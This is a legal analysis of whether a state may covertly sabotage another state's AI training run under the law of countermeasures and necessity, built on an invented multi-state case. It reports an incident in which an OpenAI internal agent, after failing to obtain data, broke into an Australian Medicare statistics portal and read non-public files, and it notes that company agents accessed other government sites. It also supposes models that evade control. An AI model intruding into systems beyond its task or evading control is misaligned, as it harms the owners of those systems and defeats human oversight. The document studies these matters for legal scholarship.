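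But calling an obligation *erga omnes* only identifies who may complain about its breach, and does not show that the obligation exists. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation, yet it found no comprehensive ban on them in custom or treaty. If danger alone did not create a ban on using weapons built to kill, it is unlikely to create one on research that might go wrong. The *erga omnes* argument therefore matters only if State A can first show a breach of another duty, such as the duty of prevention. A state other than the direct victim might then be entitled to complain.

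### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia illustrates how far a laboratory's conduct can be from wrongdoing by its government. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to obtain non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models. The agent read non-public files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

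OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September. The office of Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, learned of it nine days later. He then complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an official inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. These are steps against a company under Australian law and do not amount to an accusation that the United States broke international law.

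Nothing in these accounts suggests that American officials told OpenAI to enter the portal, controlled the operation or adopted it afterwards. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said even OpenAI had not asked the agent to break in. The intrusion is therefore not attributable to the United States, however careless the company was.

The remaining accusation, that the United States failed to supervise OpenAI, would be weak on the facts of June 2026. Australia would have to show that American officials knew, or should have known, that the company's internal agents were likely to break into foreign systems. The harm may also have been too small, since Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and the government has since published it.

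Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. After such disclosures, a government could no longer call the risk unforeseeable, so a repetition would be harder to excuse. Australia is considering mandatory incident reports, and its government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Australian law does not bind other countries, but they could cite such laws as evidence of what a diligent government does.

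A duty of prevention applies to activities in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. In the invented case, the chips are in State C, so State C may have the clearest duty to supervise the run. State B could share that duty if its authorities can give orders to the company's head office. State A's best legal complaint might therefore be against State C, which it does not regard as a rival.

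### The candidates in order of strength

For the invented case, the possible obligations rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Candidate obligation | Facts that would help State A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate a known risk of serious physical harm abroad | Tests show the model evading control, and the government does nothing | No court has applied the duty to AI |
| Assess the risk, then notify and consult | Nobody assessed the run | The duty comes from environmental law, and a late assessment may end the breach |
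| Do not knowingly let others use one's territory to violate foreign states' rights | The company's agents repeatedly hack foreign systems | Some leading states deny that the duty binds them in cyberspace, and training alone is not hacking |
| Protect the right to life | Officials ignore specific evidence that people will die | Duties to people abroad are disputed |
| Council of Europe convention | Dangerous testing outside the security exemption | Not in force |
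| General duty not to endanger humanity | Strong evidence of a global danger | No established rule separate from the duties above |
| Political commitments | A government had promised to supervise its laboratories | Not legally binding |
| Do not seek dominance through AI | None | States may become more powerful than their rivals |

Failure to regulate ranks above failure to assess because a government that ignores alarming test results has failed in substance as well as procedure. Without such results, State A could at most complain that State B had not examined the run properly. On the facts given so far, State A has not shown that State B had broken any obligation by day 60.

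### What a treaty could supply

Some people who want to halt AI development accept that the necessary law does not exist yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for governments to build the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for a halt. They treat mutual threats of sabotage as a separate scenario, which they consider more likely than a halt to lead to war.

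A draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would limit AI development by its parties, so a party that trained a forbidden model would breach a clear obligation to the others. State A would no longer have to stretch environmental law to cover software.

Article XII of the draft, which *If Anyone Builds It* sets out in full, goes further and authorises "Protective Actions" against the development of superintelligence. These may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and even military strikes. A party needs credible evidence of a violation, and its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and an executive council reviews each action afterwards.

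Under this clause, parties would largely not need the law of countermeasures to justify non-forcible sabotage against each other, because the target would have consented to it in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly decides whether to intervene, whereas under Article XII each party could act on its own judgment and face review later.

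The draft also permits action against states that have not joined, but a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. A non-party would therefore keep its right to train the model and its protection against foreign intervention. The draft also cannot widen the right of self-defence by declaring that AI may require pre-emptive action, because the United Nations Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. If State B did not join, State A would again have to rely on State B's uncertain duties under customary law.

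Even between parties, the clause would let State A keep its sabotage secret only temporarily. When it acted, or as soon as security permitted, State A would have to publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it had targeted and the conditions under which it would stop.

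## Who may take countermeasures, and against whom?

Only an injured state has a clearly recognised right to take countermeasures, and it may take them only against the state that committed the wrong. If State B ignored a duty to assess the training run's risks to other countries, that breach alone would not entitle State A to sabotage the run.

### Injured states

Under Article 42 of the ILC Articles, a state counts as injured in three situations:

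- The wrongdoer owed the obligation to that state individually. This is true of duties under a treaty between two countries, and of some general duties, such as a host state's duty to protect a particular country's embassy.
- The obligation protects a group of states or the whole international community, and the breach specially affects one of them. If a country illegally pollutes the high seas, for example, the breach injures a state whose beaches the pollution reaches.
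- The breach radically changes the position of every state bound by the obligation. In a disarmament treaty, each party gives up its weapons only because the others do, so one violation injures all the other parties, even if none of them can show any damage.

The International Law Commission wanted to keep the disarmament category narrow and expected it to arise mostly under treaties. A treaty that halted AI development would probably qualify, since a country would stop its own training runs only if its rivals stopped theirs. Without such a treaty, State A would normally have to show that State B's breach specially affected it.

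A specially affected state must differ in some way from the other states to which the obligation is owed, so fearing AI as much as every other government does is not enough. State A's lawyers weaken any claim that it is specially affected when they argue that the model threatens all humanity.

Other facts could change that. If an earlier version of the model had broken into State A's power stations, State A would have suffered harm that most states had not. If State A had asked State B for consultations about the training run and received no answer, it could also argue that State B owed it a reply individually, much as countries that share a river may owe each other individual duties. State B would respond that a river connects only a few identifiable neighbours, while the danger from the run affects all states.

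### The rights of other states

A state that is not injured may still hold the wrongdoer responsible under Article 48 if the breached obligation protects a collective interest of a group to which the state belongs, or is owed to the international community as a whole. The state can then demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make reparation to the victims.

A state that was not itself injured cannot claim compensation for itself. In 1923, after Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, France won damages because a French company had borne the loss. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the law.

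If the duty to assess dangerous AI protects everyone, State A could demand an assessment and sue State B in any court with jurisdiction. It could also protest, which requires no special legal interest. In 2001 the Commission left open whether a state in its position could also take countermeasures.

Article 54 preserves the right of such a state to take "lawful measures" against the wrongdoer. The Commission chose those words to avoid deciding whether they include countermeasures, and left that question to the future development of the law. It had found little practice, by only a few states, and "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take countermeasures in the collective interest.

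### Sanctions as evidence

Supporters of a wider right mainly cite past sanctions as evidence. The Commission listed six cases between 1978 and 1998 in which states reacted to breaches of collective obligations without claiming to be injured. In 1986, for example, the United States immediately withdrew South African Airways' landing rights to press for the end of apartheid, although this was contrary to the two countries' air-services agreement. Later examples include asset freezes, trade restrictions and flight bans against Libya, Syria, Russia and Belarus.

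It is often unclear what these governments thought the law allowed. When Britain banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 without giving the year's notice that a treaty required, it said that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds". When the Netherlands suspended its aid treaty with Suriname in 1982, it claimed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Many other sanctions break no obligation and are therefore retorsion. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did call their 2017 blockade of Qatar a countermeasure, but some of them also claimed to be directly injured.

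*Third-Party Countermeasures* argues that such ambiguous practice is not enough, and that supporters of third-party countermeasures would have to show that states believe they may break an obligation in response to a breach that concerns everyone. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, also finds the evidence still insufficient, but sees growing support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

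The best argument for a wider right is that some breaches would otherwise go unanswered. Chatham House raises the case of a government that commits grave human rights violations when no other state is injured as such. AI could create the same gap, because a danger that threatens all states equally may not specially affect any of them. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that states have done so. The sanctions also offer only a loose precedent for State A, since freezing an account is very different from disabling a data centre.

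### Acting at the victim's request

A state might also act because the victim asked it to. Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, reserves the term "collective countermeasures" for this situation. These countermeasures depend on the victim's request, and the broken obligation need not protect anyone else.

The United States accused Nicaragua of supporting armed groups in El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. In paragraph 249 of *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that such acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by those three countries, not by the United States, an outside state. Delerue doubts that this settles whether outside states may take countermeasures. The American response involved force, which complicated the case, and James Crawford thought the court might have decided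 differently if the victim states had asked for help.

The debate revived in May 2019, when Kersti Kaljulaid, Estonia's president, said that states "not directly injured" by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim. In 2007, a three-week wave of attacks that Estonia blamed on Russia had disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and media. A small state may lack the means to respond to such attacks alone, yet they probably don't amount to an armed attack that would let its allies join in self-defence.

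In September 2019 France declared that international law does not authorise collective countermeasures. Schmitt and Watts (2021) place New Zealand between rejecting such countermeasures and endorsing them, since it is only open to the idea. By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and Delerue found that 11 of them had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states. Neither the United States nor China was among the 11.

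| Position | To enforce an obligation that protects a group or everyone | At the injured state's request |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland, Poland | Costa Rica, Estonia (2021), Ireland |
| Favoured, but not clearly as existing law | Denmark | Estonia (2019), New Zealand |
| Not permitted under existing law | None | Canada, France |
| Unclear | United Kingdom | Denmark, United Kingdom |

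Delerue concludes that no generally accepted approach has emerged. Most of the 11 are European, and several do not distinguish between the two kinds of countermeasure. He notes that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind.

State A would get limited help even from the governments that favour a wider right. Poland and Ireland have in mind especially serious breaches, such as aggression, and a missing risk assessment is far less serious. Austria says that cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation owed to everyone.

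State A would have a stronger case if an earlier version of the model had damaged hospitals in another country, State E, and State E had asked for help. Costa Rica considers such a request enough for an outside state to act. Under Canada's position, as CCDCOE reproduces it, State A could supply technical and legal expertise, but State E would have to decide how to respond. Dias would allow State A to take countermeasures for State E only if the breach had injured State A at least indirectly.

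Crawford described countermeasures, and collective ones in particular, as "deeply controversial" because of their association with gunboat diplomacy. A rule that lets weak states ask strong ones for help also gives strong states more occasions to intervene. In an AI race, the state that helps may be the wrongdoer's main competitor.

### The target of the countermeasure

Even an injured state may aim a countermeasure only at the state responsible for the wrong. The measure may still cause incidental losses elsewhere. If a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure, for example, companies may lose business or go bankrupt. Other states can't complain about such losses unless the measure violates their own rights, in which case it remains unlawful towards them.

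The harm to State B's company therefore does not in itself rule out a countermeasure, because State A would be suspending its duty not to intervene in State B's affairs. The location of the data centre is a greater difficulty, because State B's misconduct does not excuse an intrusion that violates State C's sovereignty.

State A would need a separate wrong by State C, such as a failure to supervise the data centre, and that wrong would also have to injure State A. Both governments could be responsible for the same danger. The Commission notes that Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines in the *Corfu Channel* case, but that nobody suggested this reduced Albania's responsibility. State A would then have to prove two breaches.

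### Mistaken countermeasures

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it was wrong about the earlier breach, it has no excuse, even if it acted in good faith.

In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others. The Commission reads this narrowly, to mean that a state has to judge first for itself whether it has been wronged, but a tribunal can later find that it was mistaken. France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The United States succeeded because France had broken their agreement.

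Secrecy about AI makes such a mistake likely. Suppose State A's spies report that nobody assessed the training run, but State B's defence ministry had completed a classified assessment. If State B had committed no other breach, State A's sabotage would be an ordinary wrongful act. In version 2, State A would owe reparation for at least the $201.6 million in lost computing time. State B would also become an injured state, entitled to take countermeasures against State A.

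### Acting before the breach

A countermeasure must respond to a wrong that has already happened. Suppose a treaty between States A and B requires each to assess the risks of any large training run by a fixed day, and State A sabotages State B's run on day 60. If the deadline is later than day 60, State B has not yet breached this requirement, so the sabotage cannot be a countermeasure to such a breach.

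If the deadline was day 50 and State B ignored it, State B has breached an obligation it owed to State A individually. State A is therefore an injured state, and its operation could qualify as a countermeasure if it also met the conditions on notice, reversibility and proportionality.

If the deadline is day 80, State B has not breached any obligation on day 60. Sabotage by State A on that day can't be a countermeasure, even if State A has excellent intelligence that State B's leaders will ignore the deadline. The sabotage would not become lawful if State B did miss the deadline three weeks later. The ILC Articles allow urgent countermeasures without prior notice, but only in response to a wrongful act that has already occurred.

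The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Czechoslovakia had built works to divert the Danube, but the court held that Czechoslovakia did not break its treaty with Hungary until it diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary had tried to terminate the treaty in May 1992, partly because of the planned diversion, and the court called this premature.

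State A's lawyers would therefore look for a breach that had already occurred. A duty to assess a project before it begins would suit them best, since State B would have breached that duty as soon as the project began. If State A can't wait for a breach, it has to rely on necessity and prove the peril.

### Obligations that countermeasures may not affect

Under Article 50, an injured state responding to a proven breach must still respect the ban on threatening or using force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms. The article does not list sovereignty or non-intervention, so a state could in principle justify breaching either as a countermeasure.

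State A could not justify its sabotage as a countermeasure if a court classified it as force. Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice argued in 2003 that a state may answer force short of an armed attack with limited force of its own, but his view would not help State A, because State B has not used force. Threats of force are also banned, so a government practising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could not justify threatening to bomb a data centre as a countermeasure.

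Human rights could matter in version 1 if the tenants included a hospital whose patients depended on the data centre. In a 1997 comment on sanctions, the United Nations committee on economic and social rights distinguished between pressure on a country's leaders and suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. A ten-day stoppage could raise the same concern.

State A must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that binds both states. If their treaty provided for arbitration, State A could not suspend that clause in response to State B's breach. It must also respect the inviolability of State B's diplomats, embassies and official archives. State A could not, for instance, justify a break-in at State B's embassy as a countermeasure, even if it was looking for proof that nobody had assessed the run.

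## Can secret sabotage meet the conditions for countermeasures?

Sabotage that State A never admits, even in private, can't meet the conditions for a countermeasure, because State B would not know how to end it. A ten-day stoppage might meet them if State A told State B's government about it in confidence, but silent corruption of the training run almost certainly would not.

Suppose again that State B ignored its day-50 deadline under the treaty that obliges States A and B to assess large training runs. State A is then an injured state when it acts on day 60.

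### Inducing compliance

Under Article 49, State A may take a countermeasure only to induce State B to meet the obligations that follow from its breach. Here State B must carry out the assessment and repair any harm caused by its failure to do so earlier. The International Law Commission stresses that a countermeasure is not a punishment.

The measure can induce State B to comply only if its leaders notice the harm, connect it with the missing assessment and conclude that compliance would end it. In version 1 they would notice the stoppage, but they might blame a technical fault or suspect the wrong country. In version 2 they would notice nothing until somebody discovered that the model didn't work. Neither version gives them a reason to carry out the assessment.

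In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by two Chinese and two European lawyers, the Chinese authors argue that even an urgent countermeasure must be perceivable, since otherwise the wrongdoer has no motive to change its conduct. They say pressure comes from the harm a state perceives, not the harm it suffers. If so, version 2 exerts no pressure while it stays hidden.

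State A could reply that some countermeasures don't depend on persuasion. In the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, the Netherlands cites shutting down systems that another state is using for a cyberattack, and Norway mentions disrupting a state's ability to carry on an unlawful operation such as election interference. These measures stop the unlawful act directly, whether or not the offending state learns who took them.

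The comparison doesn't fit the invented case, because State B's wrong is its failure to complete the assessment, not the training. Stopping the accelerators for ten days does not produce an assessment. If the treaty had banned training until the assessment was complete, version 1 would have interrupted the unlawful activity. Version 2 would not have, because it leaves the accelerators running.

Another difficulty is that State A fears the finished model, and an assessment might not remove that fear. If State B delivered a thorough assessment on day 61 and State A continued the sabotage, State A would be trying to stop the model rather than enforce the treaty.

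### A private message and a public denial

A government can deny an operation in public and admit it in private. When the accelerators stopped, State A's ambassador could tell State B's foreign ministry that State A was responsible and would end the stoppage once State B had completed the assessment. Article 52 requires State A to notify only State B. A confidential message might work better than a public announcement, because State B's leaders could comply without appearing to give in.

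For version 1, this is a good answer to the objection about inducement. But State A would be giving State B an admission it could publish or use in court. An anonymous message would avoid that risk but defeat the purpose, since State B can't negotiate with an unknown sender or check whether the sender is an injured state.

State A might prefer to hint at its role by openly demanding the assessment on day 51, stopping the run on day 60 and saying nothing more. State B's leaders might infer that State A stopped the run because of its demand and comply, so the measure could have some effect. But they would not know whether complying would end the stoppage, and State A would not have notified them of the countermeasure.

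In version 2, sending a message doesn't fix the problem with the legal argument. If State A discloses the corruption early, the company stops the run and returns to its last sound copy. If State A waits until day 100, the damage is complete and State B can't undo it by complying. State A could then only promise not to repeat the sabotage, so the lost work would look like a punishment combined with a threat.

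### The demand and the notice

Under Article 52, an injured state must call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate before it acts. It can do all three at the same time. If the two governments have already argued at length about the missing assessment, State A need not repeat its demand.

According to Chen and colleagues, the notice does not have to specify which countermeasure the injured state intends to take. State A could therefore demand the assessment on day 51 and announce on day 55 that it would take countermeasures from day 60, without mentioning the data centre.

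Article 52 also allows urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. The International Law Commission had in mind situations such as a wrongdoing state learning of a planned asset freeze and withdrawing its money from the injured state's banks before the freeze begins. The exception therefore protects the right to take countermeasures as well as the rights in dispute. It excuses the injured state from giving notice and offering negotiations, but that state must still demand compliance first.

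State A can reasonably argue that notice would have frustrated its operation, since the company could have used the warning to protect the run. But it has no good excuse for omitting the demand, because ten days passed between the missed deadline and the sabotage, and a demand for the assessment would not have revealed State A's plans.

### National positions on prior notice

Chatham House (2024) notes that the speed, scale and secrecy of cyber operations have led to debate about these conditions. Several governments allow more exceptions than the ILC Articles do. The table is based on the statements in CCDCOE's collection.

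| Government | What an injured state may omit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2021) | The demand and the notice | It is responding to a covert cyber intrusion, or its countermeasure depends on covert cyber capabilities |
| United States (2021) | The demand | Urgent countermeasures are necessary to preserve its rights |
| Israel (2020) | Advance notice | There is no absolute duty, and a warning would often let the other side thwart the measure |
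| France (2019) | Advance notice | It needs to protect its rights |
| Norway (2021) | Advance notice | Notice might reveal sensitive methods or make the measure ineffective |
| Netherlands (2019) | Advance notice | It must act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage |
| Costa Rica (2023) | The demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate | These steps would defeat the purpose of the measure |
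| Austria and Czech Republic (2024) | The notice, but not the demand | The measure is urgent |

The British exception to prior notice has become broader. In 2018 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that prior notice was the one point on which the United Kingdom departed from the Commission's work on countermeasures. He was discussing responses to covert cyber intrusions, so State A could not cite his statement in response to State B's missed deadline. The 2021 statement also covers countermeasures that themselves rely on covert cyber capabilities, whatever the original wrong was, so State A could cite it.

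The United States has been more cautious. In 2016 it said that international law generally requires a "prior demand", and that what counts as adequate depends on the circumstances. In 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer called prior notice the traditional view and said governments disagree about whether it applies to cyber operations. The 2021 US statement excuses the demand itself in urgent cases, which the ILC Articles do not.

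Other governments are less definite. Denmark thinks the procedural steps may not always be feasible in cyberspace, and Canada expects state practice to define their scope. Brazil doubts that all of the Commission's rules on countermeasures reflect customary law. So a state that acted without warning could find respectable support for its position.

### Secrecy after the operation

Governments treat prior notice as a question of timing. France refers to informing the other state "beforehand" and Israel to notifying it "in advance", and no government in the table claims a right to stay silent permanently. Chen and colleagues say a state must give notice after an urgent countermeasure. The European authors would let a state act first if it then notifies the wrongdoer and ends the measure once the urgency has passed. The Chinese authors want the notice to accompany the measure or follow promptly.

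The British reasoning could support a longer silence. A sensitive capability is still sensitive after a state has used it, so waiting a week to disclose it might not reduce the harm. But State A can protect its methods without hiding its identity, by telling State B that it stopped the run and why, without explaining how. In some cases, admitting responsibility would itself reveal the capability, and State A would then need to choose a different measure.

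Under its exception, the United Kingdom also requires a decision to act without prior notice to be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance. Permanent silence works against that purpose. Costa Rica's broad exception has the same limit, since a countermeasure meant to induce compliance can't depend on the wrongdoer never hearing about it. An exception about timing may therefore excuse State A's silence on day 60, but not its silence months later.

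### A pause compared with a corrupted model

Article 49 also requires State A, as far as possible, to choose a measure that lets it resume the obligations it has suspended. State A might read this narrowly and argue that both versions are reversible, because it could start respecting State B's rights again the day after either one.

The International Law Commission leaves little room for this argument, because it says that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice likewise reasoned that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible". The court did not have to apply this condition, because it had already rejected the measure on other grounds.

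The words "as far as possible" allow for effects that nobody can undo. The Commission's example is a state that withholds notification of an activity until the activity is over, when notification no longer has value. Version 1 has such an effect, because the company never recovers the ten days, just as the owner of a frozen bank account never recovers the use of the money during the freeze. But the company keeps all its work, and the run continues from where it stopped.

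In version 2 the company must repeat 60 days of work. State A could argue that this damage is not irreparable, since the company can train the model again and State A can pay for the computing time. But money would not restore the company's lead over competitors, which is what State A wants to destroy. State A's position would be stronger if it had kept an intact copy of the work and returned it once State B complied.

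The same words affect the choice between pausing the training and corrupting the model. According to the Commission, a state that can choose between several lawful and effective countermeasures should select one that lets it resume performing the obligations it suspended. If a pause would have persuaded State B to carry out the assessment, State A had no reason to corrupt the model.

Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* reports that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought a state could choose either of two reversible measures, while a few wanted it to choose the one least likely to aggravate the dispute. The majority view helps State A only if version 2 is reversible. Denmark has said that it is unclear what reversibility means in cyberspace, so State A could at least argue that version 2 is reversible.

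### When the measure must end

State A must end its countermeasure as soon as State B has complied (Article 53). Suppose State B delivers the assessment three days into the stoppage and owes nothing else. If State A lets the stoppage run for the remaining seven days, the company loses another $23.5 million in computing time, and State A has no legal justification for that part of the loss. If State B still refuses to deliver the assessment after ten days, State A could in principle continue the stoppage, as long as it remained proportionate.

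State A therefore needs a measure that it can stop. Stroppa describes Stuxnet as malware designed to operate on isolated networks without contact with a human operator. Such a tool could keep doing damage after State B had complied. Stroppa also doubts that the autonomous cyber tools available when she wrote could adjust their response to what is necessary and proportionate.

To end version 2, State A has to disclose the corruption. If State A stayed silent after State B completed the assessment, the company would keep wasting computing time, and that loss would be unlawful even if the original measure had been justified.

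Article 52 also requires State A to suspend a countermeasure without undue delay if State B has ended its breach and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. State A could then ask the judges for interim protection. The duty to suspend does not apply if State B obstructs the proceedings in bad faith.

### Proportionality in three cases

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. Three cases show how courts and tribunals have applied this test.

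In 1914, after Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans at a frontier fort in Portuguese Angola, German forces attacked a series of Portuguese posts. In the resulting *Naulilaa* arbitration between Portugal and Germany, the tribunal held in 1928 that reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" are unlawful. It left open whether a response must roughly match the original wrong. The International Law Commission worded its own rule more strictly because it feared that banning only grossly excessive responses would give states too much latitude.

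In *Air Services*, the 1978 arbitration over Pan Am and Air France, the American response would have cost the French side somewhat more than the French restriction cost Pan Am. The tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many countries. It found the American measures not "clearly disproportionate", though it admitted that its assessment was very approximate, and one arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts.

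In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice accepted that Czechoslovakia had diverted the Danube in response to Hungary's breach and had directed the diversion against Hungary. It nevertheless held that the diversion was disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of the water, which Hungary kept despite breaking the treaty.

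The *Air Services* award helps State A if State B's losses are only somewhat larger than State A's. The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment is less favourable to State A, because under it a measure can be disproportionate if it takes away an important right, whatever the financial loss.

### The cost to State B

The complete run needs 168 million accelerator-hours, which cost $336 million at $2 an hour. Version 1 costs State B's company 10% of that, or $33.6 million, and version 2 costs it 60%, or $201.6 million.

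Version 2 costs six times as much as version 1, but proportionality also depends on State A's injury. If the missing assessment has not yet harmed State A, there is no financial loss to weigh against that cost. This does not rule out a countermeasure, because an injury need not be financial or physical, but it makes a loss of $201.6 million very hard to justify.

Suppose instead that an earlier version of the model had broken into State A's power stations and caused $30 million of damage, and that a proper assessment would have revealed the danger. Version 1 would then cost about as much as State A lost, and version 2 nearly seven times as much. The *Air Services* tribunal accepted a response somewhat more severe than the original wrong, but a sevenfold difference is much harder to defend.

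The figures also give a rough idea of how much pressure State A needs. If the assessment would cost $5 million, then by the end of the second day a stoppage has cost the company more than compliance would. On that comparison, ten days is longer than necessary. But State B's government may fear what the assessment would find, or may value its lead in AI far above $5 million, and so resist for longer. State A could more easily justify a stoppage that it extended only while State B refused to comply than one fixed in advance at ten days.

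### The rights at stake

Money is an incomplete measure because the rule that State B broke may protect a more important interest. The International Law Commission takes into account the importance of that interest, the seriousness of the breach, the rights of the wrongdoer and, where relevant, the position of other states.

State A would argue that the duty to assess dangerous AI protects human lives and that the treaty is worthless if a party can ignore it. This argument would be persuasive if State B had skipped the assessment because it had seen test results showing that the model was evading control. If State B's officials had merely missed the deadline, the breach would be procedural, and a late assessment could largely correct it.

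The sabotage, by contrast, affects State B's right to decide its own AI policy. Version 1 interferes with that right for ten days. Version 2 destroys most of the project and so is closer to Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, although a commercial model is not a shared natural resource. As with necessity, State A weakens its own case by claiming that the model would give State B dominance, because destroying something so valuable is an extreme response to a missing assessment.

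State A could have taken a milder countermeasure by suspending its own risk assessments under the treaty. Chen and colleagues note that a response is easier to justify as proportionate when the injured state suspends the same obligation, or a closely related one. Suspending the assessments would be a strange choice for a government that fears unsafe AI, but State A would still have to explain why it went as far as sabotage.

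A state that responds to a breach by breaching the same obligation does not always cause the same effect. The Chinese authors note that China attaches great importance to sovereignty in cyberspace, whereas the United Kingdom does not recognise it as a separate rule. They add that cutting an internet connection affects a highly digital country more than others. They conclude that whether a response is in kind is only a starting point for judging its proportionality.

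Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that the injured state deserves a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference to its judgment. In return, he says, it should take feasible precautions, such as studying the target's network beforehand and helping to repair damage afterwards. He acknowledges that the law does not yet impose a full duty to take such precautions.

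This approach could help State A in version 1 if it had planned carefully and could show that it had. Secrecy makes that difficult, because State A can't easily help repair a system it denies having touched. Germany has warned that cyber countermeasures are especially likely to have unwanted side effects because networks are so closely connected. In version 1 the tenants' accelerators also stop, and the European paper leans towards counting such indirect harm when judging proportionality.

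The table shows how the conditions apply to three forms of the operation. In all three, State B has missed the treaty deadline. In the first and third, State A never admits its role.

| Condition | Version 1, never admitted | Version 1, with a prior demand and a private message | Version 2, never admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior wrong by State B | Met, by assumption | Met, by assumption | Met, by assumption |
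| Purpose of inducing compliance | Failed | Doubtful, because State A may really want to stop the model | Failed |
| Demand for compliance | Met only if State A sent one openly, though some governments would excuse its absence | Met | Met only if State A sent one openly, though some governments would excuse its absence |
| Notice and offer to negotiate | Failed, because urgency does not excuse permanent silence | Met if the message came first or State A had to act urgently | Failed, because urgency does not excuse permanent silence |
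| Reversibility | Probably met | Probably met | Probably failed |
| Ending the measure on compliance | Doubtful, because State B does not know how to end it | Met if State A stops as soon as State B complies | Failed while State A conceals the damage |
| Proportionality | Doubtful | Doubtful, but stronger if State A has suffered a comparable loss | Probably failed |

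## What is owed to third states and cloud customers who are harmed?

A countermeasure against State B does not excuse anything State A does to States C and D, because neither has wronged State A. Necessity can excuse a breach of an obligation to an innocent state, but State A might then have to pay for the losses it caused.

### The sinking of the *Cysne*

In May 1915 a German submarine sank the Portuguese steamer *Cysne*, which was carrying timber to Britain. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. Germany argued that it had declared such timber contraband in reprisal for British breaches of the rules of naval warfare. In 1930 an arbitral tribunal rejected this defence because Portugal had committed none of those breaches. The United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* quotes the central sentence of the award: "Only reprisals taken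 against the provoking State are permissible."

The tribunal accepted that a legitimate reprisal may also affect the nationals of an innocent state. It called this an indirect and unintentional consequence, which the state taking the reprisal will always try to avoid or limit.

The *Cysne* case concerned armed force, but the International Law Commission makes the same distinction for countermeasures between breaching a third state's rights and causing incidental loss. Suppose State A closes its airports to State B's airline as a countermeasure. State D has no legal complaint if hotels owned by its companies lose guests as a result. But if State A also turns away State D's airline for carrying passengers from State B, it breaks any air-services treaty it has with State D, and the countermeasure against State B does not excuse that breach.

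In version 1, State A knows that the tenants' accelerators will stop along with the training run. It therefore foresees the tenants' loss, though it doesn't want to cause it, so the tribunal's word "unintentional" fits badly. This matters less than it seems under the Commission's test, because State A breaches an obligation by causing a foreseen loss only if it owed State D an obligation not to cause it.

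### When the peril ends

State A could plead necessity against State C as well as State B, but Article 27 of the ILC Articles limits the effect of a successful plea.

First, a plea of necessity lasts only as long as the emergency. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to comply with a treaty revives as soon as the state of necessity ends. Suppose that on day 65, five days into the stoppage, a court in State C orders the company to halt the run, and the company obeys. State A must release the data centre at once. If it lets the stoppage continue for the remaining five days, the tenants lose another 3.6 million accelerator-hours, worth $7.2 million, and State A has no excuse for that additional loss.

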